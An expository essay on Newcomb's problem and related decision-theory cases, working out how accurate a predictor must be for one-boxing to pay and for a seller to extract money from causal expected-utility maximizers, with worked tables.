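# How accurate a predictor must be to profit from causal expected-utility maximizers

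## Causal and evidential expected value, and two kinds of loss

Decision theorists usually say that an agent who does not know everything that affects the outcome should maximize expected utility, and they agree on what that requires for ordinary choices. They disagree about problems in which a predictor has set the payoffs based on a prediction of the agent's choice. In these problems, an agent who considers only what his choice will cause can end up with less money than one who also considers what his choice indicates about the prediction. In some versions, he even loses money to the predictor. Whether this happens depends on how often the predictor is right and on the sums at stake.

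The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $30. The probabilities may depend on the option, which is easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass or fail his exam, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He has overlooked that he is more likely to pass if he studies. A causal decision theorist would tell him that studying helps cause a pass, and an evidential decision theorist would tell him that it is evidence of one, but the two corrections have the same effect in his case.

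### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which causal and evidential expected value rank the options differently is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted his choice. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

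| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| He takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever she saw, she would advise him to take both boxes, so he can follow her advice without hearing it. The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who did so left with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who took both left with $1,000.

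Philosophers remain split. Of the 1,071 who gave a view in the 2020 survey, 39 per cent accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31 per cent toward one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists, the figures in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* were 73 and 21 per cent. Lay opinion seems to depend on how firmly people grasp that their choice cannot change the earlier prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two studies, with a majority for one box in the first and for two boxes in the second. The paper attributes the difference to the second study doing more to rule out backward causation.

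### The two formulas

Write A for an option, K for a state of the world (here, what the opaque box contains), and V(A, K) for the payoff of A when K holds. The two expected values are then:

Causal: EV(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A, K)

Evidential: EV(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A, K)

Each sum runs over all the states. P(K) is the agent's unconditional probability for the state, and P(K | A) is his probability for the state given that he chooses A. An agent who maximizes the causal sum is a causal maximizer, and one who maximizes the evidential sum is an evidential maximizer. The states in the causal formula must be ones that the act cannot affect. When an act does influence the outcome, as studying influences whether the agent passes an exam, the causal maximizer includes that influence in the description of the states. One such state is "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not".

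A small example shows when the formulas give different answers. A closed box holds $100 or nothing, and a $10 note lies beside it. The agent can take either the box alone or both the box and the note. The example has three versions, which differ in how the $100 might get into the box.

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin yesterday and filled the box if it landed heads. The choice is no evidence about the toss, so P(K | A) equals P(K), and both formulas give $50 for the box alone and $60 for the box and note. Now suppose an attendant watches the agent choose and then fills the box with probability 0.8 if he leaves the note and 0.2 if he takes it. The choice is evidence about the contents because it influences them, and both formulas give $80 for the box alone and 0.2 × $100 + $10 = $30 for the box and note. Finally, suppose a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time filled the box yesterday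 if she predicted that he would leave the note. The evidential values are still $80 and $30, but the causal values are different because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

| Who fills the box | Evidential: box alone / with note | Causal: box alone / with note |
|---|---|---|
| A coin, yesterday | $50 / $60 | $50 / $60 |
| An attendant who sees the choice | $80 / $30 | $80 / $30 |
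| A predictor, yesterday | $80 / $30 | $50 / $60 |

The causal figures in the last row are for an agent that thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. A different probability would change both figures by the same amount, so the note would still add $10.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state in *Functional Decision Theory* that causal and evidential decision theory agree whenever events correlate with an act only because the act causes them. They propose functional decision theory as an alternative to both. Its followers one-box too, because they treat the prediction as depending on their own decision procedure, which the predictor has modelled.

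Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* works through Newcomb's problem with the original sums and a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. One-boxing has an evidential expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has one of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. A causal maximizer who is sure that he will take both boxes also thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the million is there, and expects to leave with $101,000. But he compares that sum with what he would expect from taking one box given the same 10 per cent chance, which is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and concludes that two-boxing is better by $1,000. The evidential maximizer compares it with the $900,000 that a one-boxer can expect.

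So the two camps can agree on how much money each kind of agent will make and still disagree about who chose well. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the same contrast in statistical terms. The evidential quantity is the average payoff among agents who in fact choose A, and the causal quantity is the average payoff if an outside intervention made every agent choose A.

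### Accuracy, edge and the standing assumptions

A predictor's accuracy, p, is the probability that her prediction matches the agent's choice. Unless a case specifies otherwise, p is the same for every choice, so she is as likely to be right about someone who one-boxes as about someone who two-boxes. Gallow's 90 per cent is likewise the probability that she predicted a given choice if the agent makes it.

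A predictor can have a high overall success rate even if her predictions don't vary with the agent's choice. Imagine a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing and who meets nine two-boxers for each one-boxer. She is right in 90 per cent of cases, but the opaque box is always empty, and an evidential maximizer who knew her method would take both boxes. He compares the probability of the million given one-boxing with its probability given two-boxing, and with this predictor both are zero.

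For the same reason, it helps to measure a predictor against chance. Her edge is her accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. With two options, a random guess is right half the time, so 75 per cent accuracy is an edge of 25 percentage points. The break-even accuracy is the accuracy at which two options have the same expected payoff or, if the predictor is selling something, at which she does equally well by selling and by not selling. It depends on the amounts of money at stake and can be very close to chance. In the standard Newcomb problem, it is 50.05 per cent for an evidential maximizer, an edge of 0.05 percentage points.

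These figures assume that agents are risk-neutral and care only about money, so that a million dollars is worth a thousand times as much to them as a thousand dollars. This simplification is common in the literature. If the second half-million matters less to an agent than the first, the prize in the opaque box is worth less to them than its face value, and the predictor would have to be more accurate to make giving up $1,000 for the prize worthwhile.

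Both sides also know the rules, including how accurate the predictor is. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) insist on this for their own cases in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They are right to, because a swindler who hides a rule from his victims can take money from followers of any decision theory, and his success isn't evidence about which theory is correct.

### Forgone gain and extraction

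One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The complaint is about forgone gain, where an agent pays nothing out but fails to win money. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. There was no million to take by the time they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but nobody becomes rich by changing seats.

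Gallow adds a case that is awkward for the one-boxer. Both boxes are transparent, and Fred sees $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other but takes only the million. Most one-boxers agree that he was foolish to leave the thousand behind, but he leaves richer than an evidential maximizer who saw that the first box was empty and sensibly took both. The two-boxer asks why the one-boxer's wealth should be evidence that she chose well if Fred's wealth is not evidence that he did. Gallow's one-boxer answers that Fred knew something she did not and so faced a different choice, whereas she and the two-boxer had the same options and the same evidence.

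Lewis did not expect his reply to convince anyone, and he called the dispute a standoff. His reason was that a predictor can announce that she rewards those who make the causally irrational choice, and causal maximizers will knowingly forgo the reward, but she cannot do the same to evidential maximizers. Once she convincingly announces that a million awaits whoever makes a certain choice, that choice becomes the evidentially rational one. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that a large reward, announced in advance, ever goes to people who choose irrationally.

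A predictor can also make any decision theory look bad by rewarding only people who follow a different rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches exactly those who follow it. Everyone else forgoes a fortune, but the rule is still silly. They deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged in this way, since its predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take and not to how he decides. A two-boxer can accept that description and still say that the predictor rewards the wrong act. Sjölander complains that writers on these problems often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and the complaint is fair when applied to claims about forgone gain.

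Extraction is a different kind of loss, in which an agent hands money to another party although he could have declined and lost nothing. Newcomb's problem involves no extraction, because the two-boxer gains at least $1,000 at the predictor's expense. Charging admission would not change this. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal maximizer can foresee that the opaque box will be empty for him, so he will not pay more than $1,000 to play. To extract money from him, they had to devise a new case, the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller puts money only in the boxes she predicts the buyer will not buy.

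They regard extraction as the more serious charge for two reasons. First, the alphabet trick does not produce it, because a predictor who gives prizes for following a favoured theory makes everyone else miss a prize but gives them no reason to pay her when they could walk away. Second, a causal decision theorist may grant that he would do badly in Newcomb's problem but dismiss it because nobody is likely to put him in it. The predictor has to give away a million dollars each time she foresees a one-boxer, and she gets nothing in return. But if a predictor can make money from causal maximizers, then anyone able to predict them has a motive to seek them out and set up the situation, even if it is rare today.

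The argument needs a predictor accurate enough to profit, so its force depends on the break-even accuracy. When the loss is only an expected one, the causal theorist can also ask whose expectation is meant. The two camps disagree about how to calculate expectations, and by his own calculation he expects a profit when he buys. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that a certain loss would be more convincing for this reason. Still, the buyer's formula doesn't affect how many of the boxes he buys are empty, and over many sales that number, the price and the prize determine what the seller earns.

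## Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

Nozick said only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, without specifying how often the predictor is right. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, and Gallow both use 90 per cent. An evidential maximizer would leave the $1,000 behind at a much lower accuracy.

### The break-even formula

Call the prize M and the sure sum s. A one-boxer gets the prize whenever the predictor is right about him. A two-boxer always gets the sure sum, and he gets the prize as well whenever she is wrong about him. The evidential expected values are:

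One box: p × M

Both boxes: (1 − p) × M + s

Subtracting the second from the first gives (2p − 1) × M − s, which is the one-boxer's expected advantage. It is positive when 2p − 1 is greater than s/M. That fraction is the payoff ratio, r, so one-boxing has the higher evidential value when

2p − 1 > r, or equivalently p > (1 + r)/2.

If the predictor's accuracy is p, a one-boxer finds the prize with probability p and a two-boxer with probability 1 − p, a difference of 2p − 1. In the standard problem, the sure sum is a thousandth of the $1,000,000 prize, so the two options are equally valuable when the prize is 0.1 percentage points more likely for one-boxers than for two-boxers. This happens at an accuracy of 0.5005, where both options are worth $500,500.

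Smaller prizes demand a better predictor. The table keeps the sure sum at $1,000.

| Prize | Payoff ratio (r) | Break-even accuracy | Edge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.05 points |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 5 points |
| $3,000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 16.7 points |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25 points |
| $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 50 points |

The edge over chance that the predictor needs is always half the ratio of the sure payoff to the prize. With a prize of $1,000, even a perfect predictor produces a tie, and with any smaller prize an evidential maximizer takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The $3,000 row has the same ratio as an experiment that offered a sure $1 and a $3 prize that depended on the prediction.

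Changing the sure sum has the same effect. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts Nozick's later observation that people switch sides when it falls to $1 or rises to $900,000. One-boxers who switch at $900,000 may be maximizing evidential expected value. The payoff ratio is then 0.9 and the break-even accuracy is 95 per cent, so against a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time they can expect $1,000,000 from taking both boxes and $900,000 from taking one. Two-boxers who give up the $1 are not maximizing causal expected value, because by their own reasoning taking one box leaves them a dollar poorer. They must be giving some weight to what their choice indicates.

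### The one-boxer's expected advantage

Once accuracy passes the break-even point in the standard problem, the one-boxer's advantage grows quickly, by $20,000 for each percentage point.

| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

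When the predictor is 51 per cent accurate, one-boxers do better on average, but nobody would notice this from watching a few games. Nearly half of the one-boxers leave with nothing, and nearly half of the two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. About 5,500 players of each kind would have to play before the expected gap was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. The familiar picture of rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers fits only highly accurate predictors, although the evidential argument for taking one box applies at almost any accuracy above chance.

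### Unequal reliabilities

A predictor may be better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse. Lewis (1979) allows for this in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. He wanted to show that a fellow prisoner, who may be a poor guide to one's own choice, can serve as the predictor, so he needed a threshold that covers predictors with low accuracy or with different accuracy for the two kinds of player.

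Lewis measures the predictor's accuracy by average estimated reliability, which is the average of the agent's degree of belief that the prediction is correct given that he takes the thousand and his degree of belief that it is correct given that he declines it. Because these are the agent's own estimates, the predictor's actual record matters only as far as the agent knows about it. Lewis finds that the two conceptions of rationality conflict if and only if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2.

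Only the predictor's average reliability matters when comparing one-boxing with two-boxing. Let a be the probability that she is right about a one-boxer and b the probability that she is right about a two-boxer. One-boxing is worth a × M, where M is the prize. Two-boxing is worth (1 − b) × M + s, because the two-boxer always gets the smaller sum s and also gets the prize when she is wrong about him. The difference is (a + b − 1) × M − s. It depends only on the sum of a and b, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

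| Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | $950,000 | $901,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.525 | 0.525 | $525,000 | $476,000 | $49,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | $100,000 | $51,000 | $49,000 |

The first of these predictors is wrong about nine two-boxers in ten and fills almost every box, while the last fills very few. But in each row the million is 5 percentage points more likely for someone who takes one box than for someone who takes two, so an evidential maximizer should be willing to give up any amount less than $50,000 to take one box. In his 1981 paper, Lewis also stated the condition for taking one box as a difference: the probability of the million given one box must exceed its probability given two by more than 0.001.

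A predictor who always forecasts two-boxing has reliabilities of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, just below the threshold. Lewis notes that below the threshold the two conceptions no longer conflict, and everyone should take the thousand.

### Diminishing marginal utility

Lewis defines r as a ratio of values and adds that it may be somewhat more than 0.001 if money has diminishing marginal value. A higher r raises the break-even accuracy.

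Suppose a man has $10,000 in savings and a logarithmic utility function, so every doubling of his wealth is worth the same to him. The thousand would multiply his wealth by 1.1 and the million by 101, so the thousand is worth log 1.1 / log 101, or about 2 per cent, of what the million is worth to him. With r = 0.0207, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of 51 per cent.

That figure is a little too high because the formula assumes that the thousand adds the same value with or without the million, but for this man it adds very little on top of a million. Calculating the utility of each of the four payoffs separately lowers the break-even accuracy to about 50.5 per cent. The required margin over chance is still small, though ten times that for a risk-neutral agent.

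Urgent need can make a bigger difference. In a 2019 draft of his paper, Gallow has the one-boxer concede that it may be sensible for someone who really needs the sure sum not to risk leaving with nothing. Suppose that $1,000 would meet half of an agent's needs, and that $1,000,000 would meet them all, so that another $1,000 would be of no use to him. If meeting all his needs has a utility of 1 and the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth p and taking both is worth 0.5p + (1 − p). He should take one box only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time.

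### Why accuracy makes no difference to a causal maximizer

In the causal formula, the probability of the million, q, is the same for both options, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is always higher by the guaranteed sum, whatever the predictor's accuracy, p.

The predictor's accuracy can still affect q. In Gallow's draft, if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent's probability that he will two-box is t, then q = 0.9 − 0.8t. An agent who is certain that he will take both boxes puts the chance of the million at 10 per cent, and one who is undecided puts it at 50 per cent. Both still expect to get a thousand more by two-boxing. Lewis therefore thinks it rational to take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

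Many people find the case for taking both boxes hard to accept when the predictor cannot be wrong. They argue that the agent is then simply choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Howard Sobel, describes this view as an oversimplification. The one-boxer is certain to get the million, but he would still have done better by taking both boxes, because the million was already there.

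The reply depends on what would have happened in a case that has probability zero, and some causal theorists are uneasy about perfect predictors for a related reason. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, worries that a predictor who succeeds with probability 1 brings the story too close to backward causation, so he suggests adding a tiny chance of error. A fallible predictor suits the causal theorist better because some two-boxers do leave with $1,001,000, so nobody can say that outcome was never available.

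The break-even accuracy does matter to a causal maximizer if he can act before the prediction. Binding himself to take one box would help cause the predictor to fill it. If she is as accurate about agents who have bound themselves as about everyone else, his causal calculation gives the same result as the evidential one, (2p − 1) × M − s. At 51 per cent accuracy, he would pay up to $19,000 for a reliable way to bind himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a causal theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says that causal theorists agree about binding oneself in advance, and that an AI with access to its own source code could do so easily.

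### Joyce's reply to "why aren't you rich?"

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce gave the best-known answer to the charge that two-boxers end up poorer. His version of the story, quoted in Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), has no boxes. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, but it is much easier to see that refusing the bill will not add anything to the account.

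Rachel takes the bill and Irene refuses it. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this about herself, so she had good reason to think that there was no million in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, and that in wishing to be like Irene she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Had she been that type, the million would probably have been waiting for her, and she could have taken the bill as well.

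Rachel must adjust her answer somewhat when the psychologist is often wrong. At 51 per cent accuracy she has a 49 per cent chance of the million, so she can no longer say that she could expect only $1,000. But the important part of her reply holds at every accuracy. She can still say that her chance of the million did not depend causally on whether she took the bill, and that taking it made her $1,000 richer either way.

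Yudkowsky is not persuaded, because he thinks a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice. Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist rewarded genes, but the psychologist responds only to what he expects people to choose, and Rachel was free to refuse the thousand. Yudkowsky advises people to "just do the act you envy". Joyce would say that this confuses the act with the disposition behind it. If Rachel had refused the thousand on Monday, after the psychologist had predicted that she would accept it, she would have received nothing.

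Yudkowsky also raises the stakes to test how firmly two-boxers hold their view. An asteroid is heading for Earth, the transparent box contains a deflector that works 10 per cent of the time, and the opaque box may contain one that always works. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing saves the Earth with probability p and two-boxing does so with probability (1 − p) + 0.1p, so the break-even accuracy is about 52.6 per cent. The causal argument for two-boxing still holds, because taking the transparent box's deflector helps if the opaque box is empty and does no harm if it is full, although the example makes two-boxing feel reckless.

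### Do riches show who chose well?

A one-boxer might reply that her expected return is higher. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that this begs the question, because the expected return here is the evidential expected value. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, where one-boxers are richer on average and the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

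Wells then offers a parallel case in which that inference clearly fails. An observer looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if she judged that he had blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes only the opaque box every month grows rich, while a green-eyed man who takes both boxes does not. But the blue-eyed man is rich because of his eyes, and he wastes $1,000 each time by leaving the other box. Wells argues that the same explanation applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses a brain scan, because people who one-box tend to have the neural property she rewards and so face a full box more often.

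The parallel is good but incomplete. An agent who knows the colour of his own eyes learns nothing about the box from his choice, and evidential maximizers would also take both boxes in that case, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know what the scan found, and his choice is evidence about it. The original dispute is about whether evidence of that kind should guide a choice.

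Greene traces the disagreement to two different experiments. In one, we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, and everyone who takes the thousand ends up $1,000 richer. In the other, we vary the decision theory people follow and let the predictor respond, and the followers of one-boxing theories end up richer. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about a version with transparent boxes. Causal maximizers do better if we compare agents who see the same contents, but other agents may do better if we also count which contents they are likely to see. Gallow's two-boxer concludes that we should judge an agent's rationality by the wealth he creates rather than the wealth he ends up with.

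Weatherson thinks evidential theorists should abandon the argument because it can also be used against them. In his example, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon has already predicted the player's strategy, and after hearing the announcement it guesses how the coin landed. If the coin landed heads, everyone should say "up", which pays 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 if it guesses right. If the coin landed tails, an evidential maximizer says "down" and can expect 44. But because the demon has foreseen this strategy, it can work out the coin from the announcement, and the maximizer averages only 42 over both results. A follower of Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "up" either way, so the demon has to guess at random and the player averages 127.

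People who follow Gallow's theory end up richer on average than evidential maximizers in this example, but poorer in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson adds that evidential maximizers would do better here too if the payoff of 400 were below 60, even though that payoff is irrelevant to what to do after tails, the only point at which the two theories disagree. His example does not show that two-boxing is correct, and not every causal theory gives Gallow's answer in it. But it makes it hard for an evidential theorist to use average riches as the test of a decision theory.

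### Charging for entry

The two-boxer forgoes a gain, but the predictor could not profit from him on average by charging an entry fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer's $1,000 limit applies to a causal maximizer who is sure that the opaque box will be empty. If the predictor is fallible, he will pay more because the box is sometimes full. He knows that he will take both boxes, so he will pay up to (1 − p) × M + s, which is $101,000 at 90 per cent accuracy and $491,000 at 51 per cent. Two-boxers receive these same amounts on average, so he would break even on average at the highest fee he would accept.

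A causal maximizer could overpay to play if he mispredicted his own choice. At 90 per cent accuracy, an agent who thought himself equally likely to take one box or both would value the game at $500,500. If he paid that and then took both boxes, he would lose $399,500 on average. He would have made this mistake by misjudging what he would do, and an evidential maximizer who wrongly expected to one-box could make it too.

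## The seller who leaves the predicted box empty

A causal maximizer who correctly foresees that he will two-box won't overpay to play Newcomb's problem. But he loses money in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, even though he knows all the rules and how often the seller predicts correctly.

A seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, and charges $1 for either. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. He is risk-neutral and has no random device whose outcome she can't foresee. The table shows his gain or loss.

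| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He declines | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The case resembles an older one, Death in Damascus, in which a man chooses between two cities knowing that Death is probably waiting in whichever one he picks. The philosophers who discussed that case weren't trying to show that an agent could be exploited for money.

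### Why a causal maximizer buys

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did. Here no option is best for every prediction, so a causal maximizer has to consider how likely each prediction is. But whatever probabilities he assigns, he will find at least one box worth buying.

Suppose he thinks that she predicted B1 with probability q1, B2 with probability q2 and no purchase with probability q0. These add up to 1. B1 contains money unless she predicted that he would take it, so in his view it is full with probability q0 + q2. B2 is full with probability q0 + q1. Adding the two gives

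(q0 + q2) + (q0 + q1) = 1 + q0,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more can't both be below one half, so at least one box has a 50 per cent chance or better of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. By the causal formula he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it, and he expects nothing from declining.

The buyer's expectations about himself affect which box he prefers. In the second row below, he assigns the remaining 25 per cent probability to B2, and in the third he divides it equally between the boxes.

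| What he expects to do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Best purchase, expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one box, equally likely to be either | $1.50 | $1.50 | Either, $0.50 |
| Buy B1 | $0.75 | $2.25 | B2, $1.25 |
| Decline | $2.63 | $2.63 | Either, $1.63 |

Resolving to walk away makes the boxes more attractive to the buyer, because a seller who predicted it would have filled both. The proof doesn't depend on the seller's accuracy. It holds even if the buyer knows that she is right 99 per cent of the time, because the causal formula uses the probability that a box is full, not the probability that it is full given that he buys it.

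### What the seller earns

The seller calculates her profit using the probability that a box is empty given that the buyer chooses it. This is 75 per cent, the chance that she foresaw his choice and left that box empty. She receives $1 and gives up 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so she expects to make $0.25 per sale. An evidential maximizer uses the same probability. Either box has an expected value of $0.75 given that he buys it, so he declines because he would lose $0.25 on average.

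The causal theorist can object that declining looks foolish once the boxes are open, because if the seller predicted it, both boxes hold $3 and the buyer could have had either for $1. Two-boxers usually make the same complaint about the $1,000 that one-boxers leave behind in Newcomb's problem. But declining loses no money, whereas a causal maximizer who keeps buying boxes pays out more than he gets back.

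Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that once the buyer has paid and sees which box he bought, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than a dollar. He could have predicted this before he paid.

It makes no difference whether the seller is a causal or an evidential maximizer. Under both theories, she can treat the buyer's choice, like any other event in the world, as evidence about what is in the box.

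### How large the prize can be

With a $3 prize, the seller breaks even when she is right two-thirds of the time. More generally, if a box costs c and the prize is V, she expects to make

c − (1 − p) × V

on each sale, which is positive when p is greater than 1 − c/V.

She can't just reduce the prize until she would profit at any accuracy, because the buyer has to want the box. The proof shows only that he has at least an even chance of the prize, so it guarantees a purchase only if V is more than 2c. With a smaller prize he might still buy, for instance if he strongly suspects that B2 is full. But a buyer who is sure that exactly one box is full, and thinks both are equally likely to be the full one, would decline.

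The prize must therefore be more than 2c and less than c/(1 − p). For a $1 box, that means between $2 and 1/(1 − p) dollars, the range Oesterheld and Conitzer give. The formulas for other prices and the figures below for the seller's possible earnings are calculations that go beyond their paper.

| Prize for a $1 box | Break-even accuracy | Least gain a causal maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|
| $2.10 | 52.4% | $0.05 |
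| $2.50 | 60% | $0.25 |
| $3 | 66.7% | $0.50 |
| $4 | 75% | $1 |
| $10 | 90% | $4 |

Here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, a larger prize raises the break-even accuracy, because the seller has to hand the prize over whenever she is wrong. She does best with a prize just large enough to make the sale certain. As V falls toward 2c, her expected take per sale rises toward

c − (1 − p) × 2c = c(2p − 1).

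It never quite reaches that figure, since at exactly 2c the buyer might be indifferent and walk away.

| Accuracy | Prize must be between | Expected take approaches | Take with a $3 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2 and $2.04 | $0.02 | −$0.47 |
| 0.55 | $2 and $2.22 | $0.10 | −$0.35 |
| 0.75 | $2 and $4 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 1 | $2 and any higher sum | $1 | $1 |

At 51 per cent accuracy, the seller can make an expected profit of almost 2 per cent of the price on each sale, or almost $20 on a $1,000 box. She would need time and capital, because with the prize close to twice the price, each sale is nearly an even-money bet that she wins 51 per cent of the time. It would take about 10,000 sales for her expected profit to reach twice its standard error. At 55 per cent accuracy it would take about 400 sales, and at 75 per cent about 12.

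Chance is 50 per cent here even though the buyer has three options. A seller who knows that her customer is a causal maximizer knows that he will buy something, so she never predicts a refusal, and a blind guess between the two boxes is right half the time. (With more boxes for sale, she can be wrong most of the time and still make money.)

A risk-averse buyer is slightly better protected. A man with $10,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, who thinks a $1,000 box has an even chance of being full, will buy it only if the prize is more than about $2,111. The seller then has to be right more than 52.6 per cent of the time to profit. For a $1 box, the man's risk aversion makes almost no difference.

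### Armstrong's repeated game

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described an almost identical scenario before Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper appeared. A player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If his answer matches the prediction of a being called Omega, he loses 1 unit of utility and faces the same choice again. If it doesn't match, he gains 3 and the game ends. Each round has the same payoffs as buying a $1 box with a $4 prize. A causal maximizer always thinks that at least one of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of differing from the prediction, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 by playing.

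Because the game repeats after each loss, he can lose far more than the price of one box. If Omega is right with probability p in every round, he loses p/(1 − p) units on average before he wins his 3. On average, he breaks even at 75 per cent accuracy and loses a net 6 units at 90 per cent. Against a perfect predictor, he never stops playing. Armstrong objects that such a player can't learn from this. He may be convinced that Omega predicts everyone else perfectly, but each time he considers his own next answer, he finds one that looks like a good bet.

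### A seller who knows no more than the buyer

One might object that the seller wins because she has inside information. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal a fault in the victim's reasoning, so the bookmaker shouldn't know more than the victim does. Otherwise the victim could lose without reasoning badly, just as rational gamblers can lose money to a jockey who has agreed to throw a race.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this by having an outside predictor study the buyer, fill the boxes by the usual rule and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside. She then knows exactly what the buyer knows, which is the rule and the predictor's accuracy. She can still offer either box for $1, and whichever box the buyer picks is empty three times in four and worth $0.75 on average.

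The seller's profit doesn't depend on private knowledge of the contents. Just before the sale, she and the buyer know the same things about the boxes, but they disagree about what the box he is about to buy is worth, because only she takes into account that he is the one buying it. The predictor still needs some insight into the buyer, so a causal theorist who thinks nobody could have that insight will object to this version too.

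### Is the case irrelevant?

A causal theorist might accept this and say that his theory was never meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They admit that there is little to say against it, but they doubt that many decision theorists will want to use it. The Adversarial Offer is very similar to Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists have used for decades to show what is distinctive about their view. It would be odd to count the theory's verdict on Newcomb's problem as a success but exclude the Adversarial Offer.

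They add that even if the reply works, we still need an account of how a predictable agent should choose, and a computer program whose code others can read is very predictable. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes some progress on this. It describes agents who face a long series of decisions and learn from the results. Such an agent considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and a promised reward. If the promised reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of what was promised. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed what it earns, on average and in the long run.

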